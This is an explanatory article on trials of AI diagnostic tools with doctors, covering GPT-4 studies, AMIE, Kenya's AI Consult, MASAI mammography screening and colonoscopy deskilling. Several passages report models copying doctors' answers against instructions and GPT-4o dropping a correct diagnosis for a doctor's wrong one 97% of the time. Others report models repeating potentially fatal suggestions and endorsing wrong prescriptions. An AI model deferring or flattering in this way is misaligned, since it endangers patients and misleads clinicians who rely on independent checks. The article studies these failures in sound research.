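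Medical students gained even more in another trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, which randomly assigned 68 students to use either ChatGPT-4o or only traditional resources. Students with ChatGPT-4o got their top diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. They also did better than the model alone, so inexperienced people can sometimes improve on an AI's answer.

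An AI helps clinicians much less when it is no better than their other tools. In the ALLIANCE trial, Kremer, Knitza and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model system certified for medical use in the European Union. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, tried to diagnose three published cases of uncommon diseases. Those with Prof. Valmed got 33.3% right, and those with their usual resources got 35.0%. The system alone also got 33.3%, so copying its first choice would not have made the doctors more accurate.

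The doctors did save time, averaging 94 seconds per case compared with 206. They were about as accurate, so this would be a real benefit if it held in practice. But with only three cases, one that the system happened to get right or wrong could change its score by 33 points.

The doctors in both groups had also diagnosed each case before using their assigned tools. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy then rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed, and from 23.3% to 35.0% with the usual resources. Without the second group, the software would have appeared to raise accuracy by half. The chest-pain trial had no such comparison group, though its doctors could already consult references before giving their first answers.

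Doctors' confidence rose more than their accuracy when they used Prof. Valmed. Their average confidence went from 39% before using it to 57% afterwards, when only a third of their diagnoses were right. The control group was overconfident too, so the software wasn't the only cause.

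## Which ways of working together change the result

In the first trial of GPT-4 for diagnosis, doctors who had the model did much worse than the model alone. Several of the same researchers later gave the same six written cases to new doctors, but instructed GPT-4 to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. The AI clearly helped this time, and Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) credit the redesign in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*.

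### Two assessments and a comparison

The 70 participants were US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, who had an hour to finish as many cases as they could. Some gave each case to the AI first, read its five most likely diagnoses and seven suggested next steps, and then wrote their own answers. The others answered first, using only their usual references. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise their answers after reading its response.

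In both versions, the system could produce a table of all the diagnoses, showing whether each came from the doctor, the AI or both, with a short critique. The table was meant to make doctors think about disagreements, which they could then discuss with the AI.

Doctors averaged 85% when the AI answered first, 82% when it answered second and 75% with references alone. The AI alone averaged 87%. Its median was 89.5%, which is probably the source of the 90% in the paper's abstract.

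The doctors who saw the AI second scored 75% on their first answers and 82% after seeing it. Some of that rise may come from looking at a case twice, which also helped the group without AI in the ALLIANCE trial. A second look can't explain the 85%, because that score came from different doctors, who answered each case only once.

It is less certain that the redesign caused the difference. No group in this trial used ordinary GPT-4, and the doctors were more familiar with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

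The overall difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But doctors who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (plausible range 1.1 to 16). They may have scored higher only because they followed the AI more closely. Following it usually helped, because the researchers planted no errors and this AI scored higher than unaided doctors.

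Who answered first also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 exchanges, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it answered first. The researchers had told the model to ignore the doctor's answers and analyse the case independently.

Agreement between a doctor and an AI is much less informative when the AI copies some of the doctor's answers. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question about 400 patients and gets 100 wrong, and an AI with unrelated errors is right 90% of the time. If the AI works independently, it disagrees with 90 of the doctor's 100 wrong answers, and the answers they agree on are right 96% of the time. If it repeats the doctor's answer for half of the patients, it disagrees with only 45 of the wrong answers. The two then agree more often, but the answers they agree on are right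 only 84% of the time.

Newer models also copy doctors' suggestions, though some do so much less. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 difficult published cases to 21 versions of eight models, with and without a doctor's list of diagnoses and next steps. An expert's list containing the correct diagnosis made every model more likely to include it, by 20 percentage points on average, although part of this gain came from copying the list. A list that omitted the correct diagnosis made the models less likely to include it, by 5.4 points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

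The faulty lists also contained harmful next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. Expert raters judged that some of these could lead to a patient's death. Over 20 attempts at each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro, on its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11%.

One remedy was to add a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the doctor's message. For GPT-5 without extended reasoning, a faulty list had reduced the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. The added statement closed this gap, but it didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. Another remedy was to run each case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. Across all the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions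 that were repeated from 32% to 5%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful ones.

Discussing a disagreement with the AI may not settle it either. When GPT-4o had chosen a wrong diagnosis and the doctor argued for the right one, it always switched to the doctor's diagnosis. When it was right and the doctor argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, it switched 97% of the time, so the doctor could learn almost nothing from its agreement. GPT-5 with extended reasoning accepted only 6% to 7% of the wrong arguments, but also only about 27% of the right ones.

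Lopez and colleagues advise doctors to consult the more compliant models before entering any opinion. This keeps the AI's answer independent, but the doctor then sees it before forming a view. Software could keep both answers independent by storing the doctor's answer, giving the AI only the case, and only then showing the two together. Bihorac suggests that hospitals ask for a demonstration of this before buying a diagnostic tool.

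### Warnings from other models

Independent answers expose disagreements, but the doctor still has to judge who is right. Ihsan Qazi, whose earlier trial used GPT-4o suggestions with planted errors, has since tested a way to warn doctors about bad advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, 72 doctors with training in AI worked through six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice, which contained serious planted errors in three cases.

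One group also saw two signals. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a red, orange or green light rating the advice for that particular case. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the advice, and the average determined the colour. According to the trial's registration, red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green meant all three models were 100% confident, and orange covered everything in between.

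If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, the light would work like this:

| Confidence of the three models | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 90%, 40% | 75% | Red |
| 100%, 100%, 60% | 87% | Orange |
| 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

The second row shows a weakness of averaging. One model's confidence rating is very low, but the doctor sees the same colour as when all three ratings are near the maximum. A hospital could avoid this by showing the lowest rating as well.

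In one trial, doctors who saw a coloured light and a reminder with the AI's advice scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than doctors who saw only the advice (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence that a design change can protect doctors from bad advice, because the advice contained deliberate errors and was the same for both groups. But the doctors saw the two signals together, so the trial can't show whether the light or the reminder helped.

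The light fails when all three models miss the same error. Suppose each model misses 30% of errors. All three would miss a given error less than 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) if their misses were independent, but 30% of the time if they always missed the same errors. Doctors would then see an orange or green light beside wrong advice, which could be worse than having no light.

Models can share blind spots because they were trained on similar texts or given the same incomplete notes about a patient. The overlap was even greater for GPT-5.1, which was rating recommendations from its own model family. That probably mattered little in the trial, because people had inserted the errors. A model is likely to miss more of its own mistakes, so the signals may catch fewer errors in ordinary use. Clinics in Kenya have used traffic-light alerts with real patients, although those alerts assess the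 clinician's decisions rather than AI recommendations.

### Help before the final diagnosis

Some researchers think AI should help earlier, while the doctor is still working out what might be wrong and which tests to order. For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) interviewed six clinicians at one hospital about a widely used sepsis alert, which calculates a risk score and warns staff when the score passes a threshold. The clinicians found the alert unhelpful, and the researchers concluded that it competed with them over the final decision instead of helping with the earlier steps. Those steps are difficult because sepsis can kill within hours, while a blood culture takes at least eight hours.

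The researchers built a prototype called SepsisLab. It draws the patient's risk so far as a solid line and the predicted risk as a dashed line, with a grey band for uncertainty. A ranked list beside the graph shows laboratory tests the patient hasn't had. If the doctor clicks on one, such as lactate, a red line and band show how the result might change the prediction.

To draw the grey band, the program fills in the missing test results with many plausible values and measures how much the predicted risk varies. To rank the tests, it simulates 500 possible results for each one and calculates how much uncertainty would remain on average. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 50%, give or take 20 points. If a lactate result would typically reduce the margin to 8 points and a white blood cell count would reduce it to 15, the program lists lactate first.

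On old intensive-care records, the model scored 0.79 without any laboratory results (guessing would score 0.5). When the program chose 9.6% of the results for it to use, it scored 0.89, almost as high as the 0.90 it scored with all of them.

This doesn't show that doctors would make better decisions. The same six clinicians tried the prototype on ten patients' records in sessions of about half an hour and liked it. One said of the tests it requested, "I will order those labs." That calls for caution, because automation bias could affect which tests doctors order as easily as which diagnosis they accept. More test results may also increase a faulty model's confidence in a wrong answer.

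In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes that the doctor choose which diagnoses to consider and that the AI supply evidence for and against each, without recommending one. This is meant to keep doctors from blindly accepting the AI's advice or rejecting all of it, and to make it harder for them to stop at the first diagnosis that seems to fit.

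One way to present the evidence is to give each finding a weight:

weight of evidence = log₂(how common the finding is with the disease ÷ how common it is without it)

In an invented example, 40% of breathless patients with a lung clot have a fast pulse, compared with 20% of those without one. The ratio is 2, so a fast pulse has a weight of +1 for a clot (the base-2 logarithm of the ratio). An earlier clot might be four times as common in patients with a new one, for a weight of +2. A normal D-dimer result might be one-tenth as common in patients with a clot, for a weight of −3.3. A doctor can see that the case against a clot rests on a single blood test and ask whether that test is reliable enough for such a high-risk patient.

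*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that uses weights of this kind to show the evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. But a hurried doctor could add up the weights and choose the diagnosis with the highest total, which would turn the display back into a recommendation.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested Miller's approach and found that people made no better decisions and engaged only superficially with the evidence for and against. One experiment can't rule out every version of the idea, but the approach depends on people weighing the evidence, which takes effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends the approach for important decisions that allow enough time, and Miller accepts that plain recommendations may be best for decisions made in large numbers. The approach would be a poor fit for sepsis,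 which is urgent as well as dangerous.

Some tools offer a recommendation and let clinicians explore the evidence behind it. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested one with 16 specialists in kidney disease and obstetrics. It showed each patient's risk over time and the findings that most affected that risk. The clinicians found the work less demanding and felt more confident, but they were about as accurate as without the tool, so their added confidence isn't clearly a benefit. Senior clinicians explored the data more and took slightly longer.

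### Reviewing an interview by AI

The designs so far mostly add to the doctor's work. Google's researchers tried to reduce that work by having a version of AMIE, the company's system for medical conversations, interview the patient and having a doctor review the results later (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*).

AMIE questions the patient by text but isn't allowed to give a diagnosis or individual medical advice. A second AI component checks every reply and rewrites any that break this rule. When the interview ends, AMIE writes a clinical note with its suggested diagnoses and plan, and drafts a message to the patient that can't be sent without a doctor's approval. The doctor sees the conversation, the note and the message side by side, and can edit the note and the message before either approving the message or arranging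 a follow-up consultation.

The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the actors under the same rules. Experienced doctors reviewed all the notes without knowing who had written them. After review, AMIE's top diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career doctors. The human groups had no training in this unusual way of working, so the gap may exaggerate AMIE's advantage.

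Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text. The time for full consultations comes from an earlier study, though, and most doctors don't normally consult by text.

Independent doctors judged that the reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Edits improved the diagnoses in 12 scenarios when early-career doctors had written the notes, and in 10 when nurse practitioners or physician assistants had. The break-even calculation for review predicts this pattern, because AMIE's original notes were better than those of either group.

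Despite these ratings, the review had some value, since the reviewers consistently corrected invented or misremembered details and often added tests or more urgent care. Some edits only shortened AMIE's long notes or adapted them for billing, which independent raters might not value. Across all the notes, edited versions were not significantly better or worse than unedited ones. But the raters thought the reviewer had made the right overall decision in only half of AMIE's cases. When they disagreed with the decision, it was usually because the notes still needed changes.

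A reviewer with the transcript can catch a false statement in the note. In one scenario, AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so judged an inflamed gallbladder less likely, but a careful reader could find the mistake because the transcript recorded the pain. A question that AMIE never asked is much harder to notice. On average, AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs that the scenario writers considered important, more than either human group. If it didn't ask the 52-year-old woman about reactions to contrast dye, her transcript would contain no hint of the allergy. In interviews, the reviewers said they wanted easier ways to contact the patient.

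In *DIAGLINK*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) also use the doctor's review to improve the system. The doctor's corrections can update a network of medical facts that the system consults for later patients, much as pathologists once added rules to PEIRS. The researchers report that doctors worked more efficiently and were moderately more accurate. The benefit to later patients depends on the corrections being right, because a mistaken one could affect many people.

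Doctors don't necessarily copy an AI's interview into their own decisions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. A classifier could hardly tell the specialists' notes on these patients from their notes on others, which suggests that copying wasn't widespread, though it may have happened in a few cases.

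### Questions in place of answers

AI can also act as a tutor. Bihorac describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues with fourth-year medical students in China. One group used an AI that gave answers on request, another used an AI that asked them to explain their reasoning but gave no answers, and a third had no AI. A week after losing access to the tools, the students tried to diagnose one difficult case.

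| How the students began | Correct a week later |
|---|---|
| AI that only asked about their reasoning | 24.6% |
| AI that gave answers on request | 14.4% |
| No AI | 9% |

Students seem to have learned more from the questions than from the answers, but getting answers was no worse than working alone. The result comes from a single case, and the analysis included only 389 of the 496 students who started. It also measures learning, not patient care. For hospitals, it is mainly relevant to the worry that doctors who rely on AI will lose the skill to correct it.

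In a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, the physician W. Michael Brode similarly recommends that practising doctors form an assessment before consulting AI, and asks developers to build this step into their software. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) offers some indirect support. It reports signs of over-reliance among doctors who received AI suggestions while still questioning the patient.

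Direct tests give less support for having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's output. Judging first didn't protect doctors in the heart-sound experiment, and in the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's output first did at least as well as those who judged first. However, that trial provides little evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

Brode's advice has another advantage that doesn't depend on those results. If doctors record an answer before seeing the AI's, the hospital can count how many errors the AI corrects and how many correct answers it leads doctors to change to wrong ones. Without that record, the hospital has only the final decision. Answering first doesn't reliably protect doctors from bad AI advice, but the record makes it worth doing for trainees and difficult cases, provided the software doesn't show the doctor's answer to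 the AI too early.

### Time, errors and evidence

These designs deal with different errors, and researchers have tested some of them much more thoroughly than others.

| Design | Doctor's time | Errors it can catch | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate assessments, then a comparison | A full assessment plus reading the AI's | Diagnoses that the doctor or the AI overlooked | Randomised trial, 70 doctors, no planted errors |
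| Warning signals | Probably a few seconds | Bad advice that other models recognise | Randomised trial, 72 doctors, planted errors |
| Suggested tests for sepsis | Unknown | Deciding without an important result | Old records and six clinicians' opinions |
| Evidence for and against | More thought for each case | Settling too early on one diagnosis | Experiment that found no benefit |
| Review of an AI's interview | About 40% less than a text consultation | False statements in the note | Randomised study with actors, 60 scenarios |
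| Questions in place of answers | More thought for each case | Gaps in the learner's reasoning | Randomised experiment, one follow-up case |

Only the review of AMIE's interviews is clearly meant to save doctors much time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors averaged 631 seconds per case when the AI went first and 688 when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled three studies and found no overall effect of language models on clinicians' time. Clinicians took an estimated 0.4 minutes longer with AI, but the true effect could be anywhere from about four minutes shorter to five minutes longer.

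A hospital could combine some of these designs, for example by having the doctor and the AI assess each patient separately and using other models to generate a warning signal only when the two disagree. That would help the doctor settle disagreements, but it would miss errors they share, and the doctor would still have to assess every patient.

Everett and colleagues compared two ways of working without deliberately adding errors to the AI's advice. Qazi's team did add errors, but tested only one set of warnings. A trial that gave doctors the same good and bad advice in both orders would show whether the order that works best with a good AI is also the safest with a faulty one.

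## What happened in working clinics

Clinics in Kenya, Sweden and Poland that have used AI provide some evidence on whether busy staff keep acting on its advice month after month, and whether their patients are healthier for it. Experiments with written cases can't show either, because they end when the doctor hands in an answer.

### An AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see nearly all the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the officers' decisions for mistakes, which reverses the usual roles.

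*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Penda introduced in January 2025. Whenever an officer fills in part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the software sends everything written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The instructions to the model include a summary of treatment guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics and examples of each kind of alert. Within about three seconds, the model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can still leave the decision unchanged. In one case, a red alert led a clinician to remove an antibiotic that the patient didn't need.

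Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the tool's checks right. An early version checked the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Penda also had to make the tool less strict about gaps in patients' histories, because it was showing more red alerts than officers could act on.

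From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The model ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could see which alerts it would have shown. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing that the study concerned an AI tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. Its first two columns are calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

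| Part of the visit | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Clinicians with AI did better, but raters still found an error in about half of their treatment plans. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only weakly on whether it contained an error (0.22 to 0.29 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect). Such random disagreement usually hides a real difference rather than creating a false one. A more serious concern is that the raters saw only the notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer ones (about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490), which can make the same care look better. OpenAI also paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

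In the first weeks, clinicians who could see the alerts left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as clinicians who couldn't. Penda then sped up the software, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote it, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the AI and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Treatment errors fell by 4% in the first month, which could be chance, and by 13% afterwards.

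Physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits that ended with a green tick, compared with 68% of those that ended with a red alert for treatment. An officer who stopped thinking about a case once the green tick appeared would make many of the errors of omission that researchers associate with automation bias.

The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 minutes without it. Eight days later, 3.8% of the patients seen with AI reported that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for follow-up. Patients' own reports may also be a poor measure of the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely than others to seek help elsewhere (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted.

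Two patients' deaths led to safety reports. In the group without AI, a young adult with chest pain died after the silent model had produced several red alerts that nobody could see. In the group with AI, an infant with fever and low oxygen died after the model had repeatedly recommended oxygen. The infant died early in the study, when the alerts didn't always appear on screen, and the researchers don't know whether the clinician saw them.

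### Harmful advice in an earlier version

A separate review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable, but it covered an older version of AI Consult. Kenyan physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The clinics and the underlying model, GPT-4o, were the same. But in 2024 officers had to press a button to get advice, which they did in 47% of visits, and the advice came as several paragraphs of text without colours. The review's figures therefore don't apply directly to the 2025 tool.

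The reviewers found safety problems, most often an inappropriate medicine, in 547 of the notes that officers had written before asking the AI for advice. Its advice led officers to remove the risk fully in 67 of these cases and partly in another 51, which together make up 8.0% of all the records. The paper's abstract describes the risk as "fully mitigated" in all 118 cases, but the detailed results don't support that.

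The AI made potentially harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%). Of these recommendations, 67 (58%) ended up in the officers' final notes, 25 fully and 42 partly. By comparison, officers removed a risk with the AI's help in 22% of the cases where one existed. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

Part of this gap may have a less alarming explanation. The researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already chosen. If the officer changes nothing, that kind of bad advice ends up in the final notes, while removing a risk requires a deliberate change. Officers made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of the records, so inaction alone would produce some of the difference, although an AI that approves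 a wrong prescription has still failed as a check.

Invented facts were less common, appearing in 3.4% of responses. In one response, the model expanded "FGC", an officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". The model also recommended tests and medicines that the officers' clinics didn't have. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with staff who lost confidence in the tool when its advice didn't suit local conditions. That may be why staff ignored so much of its sound advice. Follow-up checks found no patients injured by the harmful advice, but the review had no comparison group, and a single physician assessed most of the records.

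### Better notes, but no clear change in patients' health

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the newer version in a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial ran from April to July 2025 with 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics, and the analysis covered 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

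Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI and 2.0% of patients whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (plausible range 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment matters because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. One clinic treated 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the comparison group's. If patients at that clinic were more likely to return unwell with or without AI, the raw figures would make the AI look worse than it was.

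For every 1,000 patients, the AI probably prevented at most 13 failures, and it may instead have caused one. The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller one. They estimate that reliable evidence about deaths and hospital stays would require more than 100,000 patients. The comparison may also understate the tool's effect, because the trial began in the same clinics four days after the earlier study ended, and some officers in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool's alerts.

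The quality of documented care did improve. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the panel was more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had access to AI. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, and the model cost about four US cents per patient.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decision justified in only 284 cases. Ignoring good advice was a bigger problem with this tool than following bad advice. Even if all 195 decisions to follow the advice fully were unjustified, at least 521 of the 716 unjustified decisions were to ignore some or all of it.

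One case suggests that a two-week outcome can miss serious conditions. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent an infant home if AI Consult hadn't prompted her to look further. She heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. A child like this might well seem no worse after 14 days without a diagnosis, in which case the trial would count the visit as a success whether or not the defect was found.

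According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the Gates Foundation paid for the trial, so the funding was independent of OpenAI. Three of the trial's authors worked for Penda, and all the clinics belonged to one fairly well-equipped private network.

### One reader or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms need both. A commercial system, Transpara, scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. This is a cautious version of dividing cases between AI and clinicians, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

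About 106,000 women took part between April 2021 and December 2022, half in each group. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 under the usual system. Their reading workload fell by 44% with AI, from two readings per woman to about 1.1.

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a final count of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is a reduction of 12%, with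 a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did so. It didn't show that AI lowers the number, and the researchers note in a passage quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that it wasn't large enough to show this.

Gommers and colleagues also report that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, while the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. The first of these results is less independent than it looks. For each group of about 53,000 women, the rates above imply roughly these numbers:

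| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 339 | 265 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 81% | 74% |

AI-supported screening found about 74 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next round (interval cancers). If those 11 were all cancers that AI helped find earlier, the other 63 would either have turned up at a later screening or never have caused trouble, and both kinds raise the percentage. The European position paper cites the fact that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes as a sign of real benefit. A fall in the number of cancers found at the next round would be stronger evidence. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), which is encouraging, but the results so far don't include deaths from breast cancer.

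The MASAI results come from one version of one product in one country. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of Transpara on past mammograms. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the older version would have sent about one in eight of those cancers to a single radiologist. Updating the software can therefore change which women get a second reader.

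### How the clinics compare with written cases

In the vignette study of treatment decisions, GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 percentage points. Treatment errors at Penda fell by about 7 points. The scales differ, so the match is partly luck, but both results suggest a moderate improvement in the quality of decisions as judged by other physicians. A vignette study can't measure what happens to patients, but the Kenyan trial also counted treatment failures, and found that AI prevented at most about one for every 77 patients. Many errors in primary care do no harm that a two-week follow-up could detect. For example, a patient who takes an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold will usually recover anyway.

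AI tools also gave bad advice far less often in the clinics than in the experiments that included it deliberately. In several of those experiments, half of the AI's suggestions were wrong. At Penda, reviewers judged 7.8% of the older tool's responses and 4% of the newer tool's red alerts to be harmful or unsuitable. Hospitals need such figures to estimate how often automation bias will matter, but the figures depend on reviewers recognising bad advice from the notes alone.

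None of these studies had a group in which AI made decisions alone, so they can't show whether AI alone would have done even better. MASAI therefore doesn't show how much the remaining radiologist contributed.

Long deployments can also show whether clinicians learn. Among clinicians with AI in the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the model's first response was red for at least one part fell from 45% at the start to 35% by the end. Among clinicians without it, the share stayed between 45% and 50%. Those with AI were apparently avoiding mistakes before the tool could point them out. But the tool was still on, so the study doesn't show how they would have worked without it. Researchers in Poland studied that question, and their findings were worrying.

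### When doctors go back to working without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the video as the doctor withdraws the camera. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later or to die of it.

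Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. The doctors then did some colonoscopies with AI and some without it, and the study compared those done without AI before and after the change. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The HMP Global Learning Network gives 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points as a plausible range for the drop.

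This was an observational study, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. It did not include doctors at similar centres without AI, whose detection rates might also have fallen. The analysis adjusted for patients' age and sex, but detection rates also depend heavily on the reason for the colonoscopy. In Norwegian data, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, compared with 30% of those examined because of symptoms. If the share of surveillance patients fell by 10 percentage points and patients with symptoms took their place, the overall rate would drop by about 2.7 points without any loss of skill. A change in the mix of patients could explain part of the Polish result, though only a very large change could explain all of it.

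The journal later published letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) under the same title. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials. They also raise a problem for existing trials of AI in colonoscopy. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before AI arrived, and now find them in 28% with AI and 22% without it. A trial comparing the last two figures would show a six-point benefit from AI, although patients would be no better off than before.

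The closest thing to a replication so far found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

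| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before, unadjusted for differences between patients. The Polish study's estimate, adjusted for patients' age and sex, was a 31% drop, which is outside that range. But the two studies tested slightly different situations, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients at the time, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill might fade once doctors work without AI again. The Norwegian study had no separate comparison group either, so the less experienced doctors' ordinary progress over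 those months could have hidden a loss.

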